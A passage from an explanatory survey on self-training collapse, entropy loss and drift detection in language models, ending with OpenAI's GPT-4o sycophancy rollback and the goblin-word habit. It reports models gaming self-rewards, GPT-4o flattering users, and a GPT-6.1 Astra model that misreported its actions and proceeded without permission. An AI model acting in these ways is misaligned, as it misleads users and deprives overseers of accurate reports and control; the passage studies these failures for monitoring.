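where β sets how strongly training penalises departures from the current model. In practice, each update goes only part of the way. The formula multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β) every round. If that factor is 2, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 57%, 73%, 84% and 91%. With enough votes that the majority stays the same, its probability approaches 1. The formula doesn't mention correctness, so if the leading answer has 45% and the right one has 30%, training removes the right one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result.

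He and colleagues then checked this by training a small model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems. They rewarded confidence instead of votes, which has much the same effect. In 22 cases, the model became more certain of the answer it had already preferred, right or wrong. In the other three, training changed whether the preferred answer was correct.

On the full DAPO set, they compared majority voting with four rewards based on the model's confidence. All five improved accuracy at first and later harmed it, in different ways. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens favours short texts, since every extra token lowers the product, so the model's answers became too brief. Averaging uncertainty over the tokens favours repetition, because repeated phrases are easy to predict, so the model padded its answers with them. Majority voting and a measure called self-certainty, which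 rewards distributions far from uniform, degraded most slowly. Even with the most stable settings the researchers could find, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

Models also differ in how long they take to collapse. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, seven models took between 14 and 195 steps to fall below 1% reward accuracy. The models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with true answers, probably because their confidence was a better guide to correctness from the start.

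The same pattern appears in programming. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested four rewards based on the model's own confidence and found that they help early in training but risk reinforcing incorrect programs if it continues. The paper suggests combining them with a small number of known correct answers.

### Why wrong votes often do little harm

Majority-vote training sometimes corrects answers that most votes got wrong, which couldn't happen if it only strengthened existing preferences problem by problem. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, tested their model on 134 difficult problems. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

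Their explanation is that all the problems in a training batch change the same parameters. In a batch of 64 or more, each problem contributes less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. Errors from many wrong votes largely cancel unless they push the parameters in a common direction, while the useful parts of the update add up.

Random errors are the simplest case. If each true label flips independently with probability ε, below one half, the expected update is

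(1 − 2ε) × the update from true answers

With random label errors at ε = 0.3, the expected update is 40% as large as with correct labels but points in the same direction. The researchers compared this with systematic errors, made by flipping the labels of the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones. They measured how closely the updates agreed on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Flipping about 20% of labels at random left the agreement at 1. Flipping the same share systematically reduced it to 0.29, and flipping 31% made it slightly negative, which means training would push the model away from the right answers.

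Errors in majority votes behaved like random errors. In five models from two families, the expected update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from true answers, within measurement error. The expected update from a learned reward model, which tends to prefer the same kinds of answer on every problem, deviated slightly but measurably from that direction.

Votes are only a partial substitute for true answers. After 20 training steps on a 4-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of single answers on a standard mathematics test rose by 24 percentage points with votes and 26 with true answers. The accuracy of the majority among 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with true answers. Training with votes mostly brought single answers closer to the accuracy the model could already reach by voting, while training with true answers also raised that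 accuracy considerably.

Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, in short runs, and it came from a family known to improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. They also found that errors from successive steps accumulated slightly faster than independent errors would, so their results do not rule out the collapse that the other two teams saw later in training. Once a model starts answering 0 to every question, it makes the same error across all problems, and the errors no longer cancel.

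### Falling entropy with true answers

Reinforcement learning can narrow a model's output even when an outside verifier supplies correct rewards. Researchers usually track this with the entropy of the next token,

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

which is 0 when one token is certain, 0.33 for two tokens at 90% and 10%, and 0.69 for two equally likely tokens. Training makes rewarded answers more likely, which usually lowers entropy. The model then tries fewer alternatives and has less chance of finding a better one.

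Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, followed eleven models from four families. They used three training algorithms and no penalty for moving away from the original model. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73%, and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. The relation between performance R and entropy fitted

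R = −a · e^H + b

with constants a and b for each case. Performance in this formula can't exceed b − a, which it reaches when entropy is zero. If entropy starts at 0.5, a fall of 73% gives 78% of the possible gain, close to the reported figure.

On this account, a model trades variety in its output for better performance and stops improving once the variety is gone. The loss matters because, as *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) notes, high-entropy tokens are often words such as "because" and "however", where the reasoning can change direction. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, reports that a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps and that the agent stopped exploring.

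Developers can slow the fall in entropy. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes adding a term to the training objective that favours higher entropy, which improved test scores. Cui and colleagues instead restrained the updates to the tokens that contributed most to the fall. According to verl's *Recipe*, a guide to their method in a training library's documentation, this improved average scores by 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) describes steering entropy along a chosen curve by rejecting some of the model's samples, and reports that models could then keep improving as they trained on more data.

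Later studies suggest a weaker link between entropy and performance. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that performance can improve without a loss of entropy and that the relation depends heavily on the task. It also finds that models with a larger fall in entropy have less accurate confidence, which would be a particular problem for any method that uses confidence as a reward. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) describes a run in which entropy dropped almost to zero early on, but the model still finished with 71.0% on a mathematics test. Another run, using one of Cui and colleagues' methods for preserving entropy, fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Its answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%.

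Token entropy can rise even while a model's final answers lose all their variety. The collapsed model in Shafayat and colleagues' study had very high entropy because it wrote unpredictable text before giving the same final answer every time.

### Self-training that kept improving

Some forms of self-training avoided the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues trained for three passes on only the easiest third of the DAPO problems. Accuracy kept improving and ended about as high as it did when training used true answers on the full set. This worked whether they picked the easy problems using the true answers or picked those on which the model's votes agreed most, which requires no true answers. The majority answer is more often right on easier problems, so increasing its share does less harm.

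Taking the votes from a frozen copy of the original model also kept training stable. The model can't then raise its reward by making its current answers agree, because those answers no longer change the target. However, Wilson and colleagues found that frozen votes, though nearly as accurate as votes from the current model, gave much less of the useful update.

Training was also stable on very small sets. In experiments by He and colleagues, a model trained on 32 or 128 problems did not collapse within 600 steps, whereas models trained on 512 or more did. Once all the model's answers to a problem agree, they receive the same reward, and that problem stops changing the model. In a large set, new problems keep pushing the model toward agreement, and giving the same answer to every problem becomes an easy way to achieve it. Accuracy on other problems improved even when nearly all of the 32 majority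 answers were wrong. Self-training is therefore usable for adapting a model to a small test set, but these results don't offer a way to keep improving it on more and more data.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) also has the model answer rephrased versions of each question. On three models, its voting accuracy stayed stable while that of plain majority voting declined sharply. An answer has to stay the same when the question is reworded, which removes some accidental agreement. A model that answered 0 to everything would still pass, so the method makes that outcome harder to reach but doesn't rule it out.

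The most promising case uses a task where checking is much easier than solving. In the Countdown puzzle, the solver combines given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. Finding a solution can take many attempts, but checking one takes a single calculation. In a study by He and colleagues, models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters wrote solutions. The same models then judged whether each solution was correct, and their verdicts served as the reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model found wrong solutions that it judged correct. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of solutions that were actually correct kept rising. A version of the smaller model that had already been trained to follow instructions improved from above 60% to above 80%.

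In Countdown, the acceptance probability does depend on correctness, so the proof that self-review changes nothing doesn't apply. The model could already do the arithmetic, and the puzzle supplied the target, so self-review could improve its solutions without any reference answers or human judgements during training. Still, the weaker model improved with one wording of the checking prompt and failed with another. Countdown is also unusually easy to check, whereas a model can't check most essays, diagnoses or large programs with a comparable calculation.

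## Signs that a model has drifted

A model that rewards its own answers can earn the highest possible score even when nearly all of them are wrong, so developers need other measurements to detect drift. Drift tends to appear first as worse handling of rare cases, then as less varied outputs and poorer prediction of human text. Factual errors and misplaced confidence follow, and repetition and nonsense usually come last. The order varies between experiments, partly because researchers measure different things. In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues describe the field as fragmented and short of standard tools.

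### Rare cases and small groups

An average score can hide a large loss on uncommon topics. Suppose 2% of test questions concern a rare disease, and accuracy on them falls from 80% to 40%. That lowers the average by only 0.8 points. If accuracy on the other questions rises by one point, the average goes up. Developers therefore need a separate score for each topic or group they care about.

*Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) gave an early demonstration of drift in image generators that each learned from the previous one's output. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the share of faces from the smaller gender group eventually fell to 0%. On FairFace, a collection labelled by race and age, the images deteriorated badly but the balance between groups held. Counting the members of each group would therefore have revealed the loss of the smaller group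 on CelebA but not the decline in image quality on FairFace.

Comparing a model's scores across groups of people can also reveal drift earlier than general tests do. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a language model with half a billion parameters on 27,752 human-written biographies, then for five rounds on biographies it had written itself. They measured how much the model's ability to recognise a person's profession differed between men's and women's biographies. In the first round, this gap rose from 13.2 to 15.8, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, barely changed from 42%. By the fifth round, the gap was 19.4 and MMLU accuracy was 32%.

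In a second loop, which used a different way of prompting the model, the gap rose to 18.8 and then fell back to 13.5, close to where it started. By then MMLU accuracy was below 25%, which is what random guessing would give. Because the gap can narrow while the model gets worse overall, a developer has to read it alongside the accuracy for each group.

### Predicting the loss of a rare type

A model can also lose many of the typical examples of a rare type while the type's total share looks normal. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026), Zhang, Du and Luhan trained generators on small pictures of T-shirts and bags, 20% of them bags. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The researchers had added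 random noise to the synthetic images, which caused the classifier to label some shirts as bags and made typical bags less typical.

The researchers mainly aimed to predict such losses without running the whole loop hundreds of times. Their method uses the size of the training set, the number of fresh real examples in each round, the rare type's original share and the strength of the noise. It also requires a measure of how a model responds to a training set with a given number of rare examples. To get this, they ran short pilot loops, assembled many training sets from the saved outputs, and trained one new model on each.

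The forecast links these one-round measurements together. Let μ hold the probabilities of each possible number of rare examples in the first training set. Each P gives the probability that x rare examples in one round's training set lead to y in the next, and h gives the probability that a model trained on x of them fails. The risk of failure after six rounds is

R = μ · P₀ · P₁ · P₂ · P₃ · P₄ · P₅ · h

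A model fails if its most typical rare outputs have dropped below half their original share.

Zhang and colleagues fixed their forecasts before running the loops that tested them. On simple two-dimensional data, with 128 training examples per round, their risk forecasts were off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points for nine of ten kinds of generator. In one setting, they predicted a 25.6% risk and observed 26.4%. The average error for the tenth, a diffusion model with a common sampling shortcut, was 16.4 points. It produced more outliers in every round, so measurements from single rounds were a poor guide to later ones. On the clothing images, the average error was 3.1 points over four settings, compared with 10.8 for a simpler forecast that assumed each model copies the proportions in its training set.

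The method is still far from use on a large model. The researchers tested only one pair of clothing types and no language models. The measurements also don't carry over to different conditions. Those taken without noise predicted a 9% risk for a noisy loop whose actual risk was 35%. Somebody has to name the rare type in advance, so the method can't warn about a loss that nobody thought to look for.

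### How many answers to sample

A simpler check is to draw many answers and count. Suppose a certain type of answer should appear once in 1,000. If its rate hasn't changed, the chance that n independent answers contain none is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

If a type of answer is expected once in every 1,000 answers, it takes about 3,000 answers without an example to be 95% confident that the rate has fallen below that. For other rare types, the number of answers needed is roughly three divided by the expected rate, so a type expected once in a million answers requires about three million.

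This test detects a complete loss much better than a partial one. If the rate has halved, 3,000 answers will still contain at least one example 78% of the time. Detecting a halving four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, takes about 21,000 answers. A developer who watches 100 such types should also expect about five false alarms, in which a type is missing from 3,000 answers by chance.

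The count also depends on the accuracy of the program that recognises the rare type. If the program wrongly flags 0.5% of other answers, the count will be about 15 in 3,000 even after the type has vanished. Asking the model directly about a rare subject takes far fewer answers, but it tests whether the model can still answer questions about the subject, not how often the subject comes up unprompted.

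### Variety of wording and meaning

The simplest measure of variety is distinct n-grams, the number of different n-word sequences in a text divided by the total number of sequences. Repeated phrases lower it. But two paraphrases of one idea count as different, and random words get a nearly perfect score. The measure also tends to fall as texts get longer, so the texts compared should be the same length. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023) was an early study of how linguistic diversity, rather than performance, changes in a training loop.

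Entropy is harder to interpret because researchers compute it in several ways. One way is to measure how evenly each output uses its words and average the results. *SOL* (2026) reports a test in which this average stayed at about 5.44 while the outputs all became identical. Generative perplexity, which measures how well another language model predicts the text, improved from 14.1 to 8.9. Neither measure revealed the collapse because both score each text separately, and the words within each text were still varied.

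*Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) proves that if a score grades each output separately, a generator can reach the best possible average by repeating its best-graded output. If developers combine two such scores, the generator needs to repeat at most two outputs to do the same.

The Vendi score avoids this by comparing outputs with each other. A program rates the similarity of every pair among n outputs from 0 to 1 and puts the ratings in a table K. It then computes

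Vendi score = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ)

where the λs are the eigenvalues of K/n. The result is an effective number of different outputs. A hundred identical answers score 1, while ten unrelated groups of ten identical answers score 10.

Even the Vendi score changes little when rare types of answer disappear. Suppose 1,000 answers fall into 20 unrelated types, ten common ones with 99 answers each and ten rare ones with one answer each. The Vendi score is 10.6. If all ten rare types disappear, it falls to 10, a drop of about 5%, although half the types are gone.

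The score also depends on how the program judges similarity, and judging similarity of meaning usually requires another model. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) notes that NoveltyBench, a benchmark of variety, takes its labels from a classifier that is right 79% of the time. A measure that agrees with those labels may simply share the classifier's errors.

A model's outputs can also become less varied in substance while their wording stays about as varied as before. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) followed an AI agent that repeatedly edited machine-learning code. A measure of surface diversity stayed between 0.66 and 0.68, while an entropy measure fell from 1.76 at step 30 to 1.18 at step 300, which is like going from about six equally common options to about three.

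Checking for drift requires measuring both quality and variety. *Diagnosing Diversity Collapse and Validating Mask-Conditioned Diffusion for Labeled Microtubule Microscopy* (2026) reports that the realism of generated microscope images kept rising late in training as their diversity fell. Choosing a model by realism alone would therefore favour a collapsed one, while choosing by diversity alone would favour incoherent images. For text, *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) recommends reporting quality, diversity and distance from a reference distribution together.

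### Predicting human text

Perplexity on human-made text shows whether a model's probabilities still fit human writing. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens))

Perplexity must be measured on human-written text kept out of training. Proskurina and colleagues instead measured it on each round's own training data, where it improved from 16.1 to 10.6 while MMLU accuracy fell by ten points. Perplexity probably improved because the model's own biographies were easier to predict than human ones.

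Perplexity on held-out human text is more trustworthy but can show drift late. Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, tracked it in two GPT-2 training loops, one with no safeguard and one that kept 10% real data in the mix. Zhang also tracked the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions on a fixed set of prompts.

| Generation | Entropy, no safeguard | Perplexity, no safeguard | Entropy, 10% real data | Perplexity, 10% real data |
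|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

In the loop without a safeguard, entropy had dropped by a quarter at generation 2, when perplexity was at its lowest. In five similar runs on children's stories, entropy typically fell below half its starting value at generation 4 and perplexity passed five times its previous minimum at generation 6, so Zhang reports a median warning time of two generations.

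That warning time depends on the thresholds chosen. In the GPT-2 loop, entropy crossed the halfway mark at generation 4, but perplexity had already doubled from its lowest value by then. The same rule would have raised a false alarm at generation 2 in the loop with 10% real data, which later recovered. In the story experiments, perplexity may have improved early simply because the first few models were still learning from real stories. The synthetic share rose in steps and reached 100% only at generation 4.

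Perplexity is an average over tokens, so it hides declines that affect only a few of them. It can also get worse for harmless reasons, such as when a developer deliberately trains a model to write in a different style from the test text.

### Facts and confidence

A model can keep writing fluently after it has started getting facts wrong. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied this in Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with 1 billion parameters. They started with 8,000 Wikipedia passages of 64 tokens each and replaced 25%, 50% or 100% of the training material with continuations written by the previous model. They repeated this for about 15 generations, training each for half a pass over the data. They tested the models on 100 questions from each of five MMLU subjects, including world religions and US history.

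Accuracy started to fall late in the experiment with 25% synthetic data, around the middle with 50%, and early with 100%. In the two mixed loops, the model kept answering in the right format as its answers got worse. In the fully synthetic loop, it later lost the format too, and accuracy fell to 28% or less, close to random guessing.

One question, based on a passage about Hernando Cortés, was about Spanish motives in the Americas. The original model chose the correct answer, expanding Spanish territory, with a probability of 0.999. In the loop with 25% synthetic data, the sixth generation chose a wrong answer, escaping oppression at home, with a probability of 0.936. By the tenth generation, that probability had risen to 0.982.

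The timing of the collapse depended on the prompt. In a separate test on US history, accuracy collapsed around generation 6 when the prompt included worked examples, and around generation 8 when it asked for a short answer. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the paper gives a mean accuracy of 0.72 for the short-answer prompts, but the accuracy axis on its graph of that experiment stops at 0.35. A factual test also covers only the facts included in it, and 100 questions per subject are too few to reveal small changes.

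Comparing confidence with correctness can show trouble that accuracy alone doesn't. The usual measure is expected calibration error. A program sorts answers into bins by the model's confidence, then computes

calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. A model that is 90% confident on every question but right on only 60% has an error of 0.30. A model that guesses among four options with 25% confidence has an error of about zero, so good calibration doesn't mean that a model knows anything. Errors can also cancel within a bin if the model is overconfident on rare topics and underconfident on common ones.

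### Repetition and nonsense

The last signs to appear are the easiest to see. In the fully synthetic loop run by Keisha and colleagues, the first generation wrote a coherent passage about a video game. The eighth kept repeating a phrase about neighbouring kingdoms, and the fifteenth produced mostly repeated fragments and symbols.

A program can detect much of this without access to the model's probabilities. *No Model Required* (2026) estimates entropy from repeated patterns in the text alone, and reports that the estimate tracks collapse over rounds of fine-tuning. The estimate worked less well when models repeatedly rephrased existing text, because that damage was less visible in the text's surface patterns.

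More elaborate automatic judges can fail at this stage. Keisha and colleagues used a language model to estimate whether each response followed logically from the correct answer. In the fully synthetic loop, the model's score rose late in the experiment because long stretches of gibberish happened to share words with the correct answers.

### A rising reward and a falling test

In reinforcement learning, the clearest sign of drift is a reward that keeps rising while performance on an independent test falls, as happened in Shafayat and colleagues' majority-vote training. This pattern suggests that the model has found ways to raise its score without improving its answers.

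A rising reward and a falling test score are more informative together than either is alone. Reward also rises when training succeeds, and a test score could fall because of bad data or an unsuitable training setting. The test also has to draw on evidence that the reward doesn't use. If the same flawed judge supplies both scores, they can rise together while the answers get worse.

Small changes in a model's score may be noise. A model that gets 60% of 500 questions right has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a two-point drop on a fresh set of questions is weak evidence of drift. Giving every checkpoint the same questions makes comparisons more precise, and a decline over several checkpoints is stronger evidence than a single low score.

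### What programs can watch and what people decide

Most of these measurements can run automatically in every round, provided the measuring conditions stay fixed. *SIGMA* (2026) followed loops for 50 generations using the same prompts and generation settings, and an unchanging model to represent the meaning of each output. A change in any of these could have shifted the measurements even if the model being tested had not drifted. Xie and Hu propose using entropy, distinct n-grams and accuracy on rare subjects as automatic triggers for a rollback.

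Someone has to choose the threshold for a trigger, though. *ForTIFAI* (2025) compares training methods by their time to failure, the number of rounds before performance drops below a set level. The result depends on that level, and choosing it requires a judgement about how the model will be used.

| Sign | What a program can compute | What people have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Rare cases | Accuracy and frequency for each listed group | Which groups and topics belong on the list |
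| Variety | Distinct n-grams, entropy, Vendi score | How much variety the task needs |
| Fit to human text | Perplexity on held-out writing | Whose writing the model should fit |
| Facts | Agreement with an answer key | Which facts matter and whether the key is right |
| Confidence | Calibration error | How harmful a confident mistake would be |
| Repetition | Share of repeated phrases | Whether the repetition serves a purpose, as in a song |

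A program can also compare a model's outputs with an archive of human text and list everything that has become rarer, including things nobody thought to check for. Some of those changes will be intentional. For example, a developer may want fewer insults, or the same answer to a maths problem every time. People can often decide once which changes are acceptable and store those decisions as lists and thresholds, so detection doesn't require a person in every round. Faults that no stored rule covers are harder to detect, and sometimes a person notices them first, as some of OpenAI's testers did with GPT-4o in April 2025.

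### Keeping the test outside the loop

Detecting drift depends on a test that the loop can't change. In one experiment by Wyllie and colleagues, each of 40 successive classifiers learned to sort coloured digits using labels that its predecessor had assigned. The classifiers were nearly 100% accurate and almost perfectly fair when measured against their predecessors' labels, but their accuracy on held-out data with the original labels fell by 10% to 15% over the 40 generations.

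Small disagreements are enough to cause this. If each classifier differs from the previous one on just 0.4% of images, and the differences never cancel, then after 40 generations the share of labels that still match the original is

0.996⁴⁰ ≈ 0.85

Every single comparison would show 99.6% agreement.

A test can become part of a training loop in less obvious ways. Test questions published on the web may appear in the next training set, and a developer may ask the current model to write new questions or correct the answer key. Training data can also be chosen to suit the test. Keisha and colleagues found that accuracy on religion questions declined 15 times more slowly when they trained a model on passages about religion, but they had selected those passages for their similarity to the test questions.

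A test used to choose between checkpoints becomes part of the loop, even if its questions never appear in the training data. It determines which models are kept, much as a verifier determines which outputs are kept, so any blind spot in it affects every later round. A developer who selects models this way needs a second test that plays no part in the selection. That test can use human writing, instrument readings or problems with computable answers, since all of these come from outside the loop, but it needs new material as the world changes.

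## Two drifts in ChatGPT and how they were repaired

OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two drifts in ChatGPT. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made it flatter users. Later that year, newer models began to mention goblins in unrelated answers. Reward signals drove both changes, so neither is model collapse in the strict sense, although some commentators used the term for the goblin habit. That habit started with a reward, then passed through a training loop when OpenAI reused answers that mentioned goblins as training data.

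### A new reward for GPT-4o

In the year after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. Developers often test the many small changes in such updates separately, then combine them into one model. The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

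One of the changes was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a post from 29 April, attributes the mistake to too much weight on short-term feedback.

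OpenAI did not publish the weights, but a made-up example illustrates how a modest change could have a large effect. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer two points higher. If the primary reward has weight w and the ratings have weight 1 − w, the frank answer's overall lead is

w · 1 − (1 − w) · 2 = 3w − 2

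Lowering w from 0.7 to 0.6 changes the lead from 0.1 to −0.2, so training favours flattery instead of frankness, even though neither reward's score for either answer has changed.

OpenAI also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general.

### Good scores and uneasy testers

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on *New York Times* interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about this period. It reports that engineers made many candidate versions of the update and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing the results. A version that employees called HH stood out. Users preferred its answers and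 were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI's automated tests, which covered maths, coding, chat and personality, also generally showed good results. None of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, discouraged it. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI had some tests for hallucination and deception but mostly used them to track progress rather than to stop a release.

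The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of evidence that the new reward used. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained to earn thumbs-ups will also do well in the test.

Experienced staff also tried out the update before launch, in what the company called "vibe checks", and some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that the testers were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users, and three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

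The two accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was, and therefore on where the failure lay. OpenAI says the testers sensed a problem but did not identify it, while the employees say the testers identified it and the company released the update anyway. In both accounts, managers chose the favourable numbers over the testers' unease, which OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

### Four days to roll back

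OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Complaints started almost immediately. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one user jokingly pitched a cafe for soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the plan had potential. The company monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it had decided to withdraw the update.

OpenAI made the first repair late that night by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with a user's messages. This could reduce the flattery quickly without retraining. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable. The full repair was in place about four days after the release was complete.

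Teams also met on Monday to work out the cause. They examined what had gone into HH and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The rollback didn't depend on this diagnosis, since OpenAI only needed to know that the new version was worse and to have the old one available.

But the old version, which OpenAI had released in late March and employees called GG, was sycophantic too, so the rollback removed only the latest drift. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't roll back further because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

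An earlier sign came in March, when Altman and other company leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The repair didn't come until August, about five months after the emails, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less validating default model, GPT-5.

The delay mattered because so many people were using the chatbot, about 500 million a week according to OpenAI's first post. *The New York Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalised and three died. These cases don't measure the April update's effect, since HH was available for only a few days and the count doesn't separate sycophancy from other causes.

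### What happened after the repair

In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford University and Common Sense Media, a non-profit organisation, compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. They found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, but it still couldn't pick up harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

Some users disliked the change and said the new model was colder. Lambert's *Lecture 13* describes a backlash so intense that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within about 24 hours of withdrawing it. Users protested again when the company moved to retire it permanently in February 2026. The commercial pressure that had favoured HH also remained. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

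This makes "human feedback" an awkward label for what repaired the model, because users' ratings had also helped cause the drift. Users' complaints exposed it, and other users then objected to the less flattering replacement. The complaints were useful partly because people wrote what was wrong, whereas a thumbs-up doesn't show whether an answer was good or just pleasing.

OpenAI promised to treat faults in behaviour, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing. For some releases, it planned an early trial in which volunteers could give direct feedback.

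A later decision appears to follow that policy. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company cancelled the model's planned October 2026 release. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to laziness than its predecessor, but it wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. In April 2025, OpenAI had let good results elsewhere outweigh concerns about behaviour and had to withdraw the release afterwards, but this time it acted on such concerns before release.

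### The first goblins

OpenAI discovered the goblin habit in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included in the check. OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

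The company didn't find this especially alarming at the time, which is understandable. A percentage increase doesn't show how common a word is. If "goblin" had appeared in one answer in 100,000, a 175% rise would bring it to fewer than three in 100,000. A single goblin in an answer could also be charming, and no test score had dropped.

A few months later, staff and users noticed a much larger rise in GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI looked at where the word appeared, and found it concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. This was one of several optional styles, and its system prompt asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor who avoided taking serious subjects too solemnly. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. Relative to the number of responses, that is

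(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as many mentions as in the rest of ChatGPT. A fashion for goblins on the internet would probably have spread more evenly.

OpenAI also compared the personalities across releases. The figures below come from its chart, as reported by Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026) and, for the default personality, by *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026).

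| Personality | Change in "goblin" use from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | New level as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881.4% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737.3% | 8.4 |
| Cynical | +452.9% | 5.5 |
| Default | −3.2% | 0.97 |

### Finding the reward

These figures suggested a link to the training for the Nerdy personality but didn't identify the cause. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with these words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

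Comparing answers to the same task rules out one alternative explanation, that some tasks invite both goblins and high scores. It doesn't completely isolate the effect of the word, because answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to encourage playfulness. A more direct test would be to replace "goblin" with a plainer word in otherwise identical answers and score them again. The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how much higher the scores were.

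OpenAI then had to explain why goblins appeared outside the Nerdy personality, where the reward didn't apply. It tracked how often the model mentioned goblins during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The company concluded that the model had learned the habit under the Nerdy prompt and carried it over to other prompts.

The default personality fits this explanation less well, since its use of "goblin" fell slightly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The two findings needn't contradict each other, because one comes from tracking a model during training and the other from comparing released models in use. The increases in Quirky and Cynical also suggest that the habit spread, but before GPT-5.5 it seems to have spread mainly to the other playful or opinionated styles, not to ChatGPT as a whole.

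### From reward to training data

Reusing the model's answers gave the habit a second way to persist. OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
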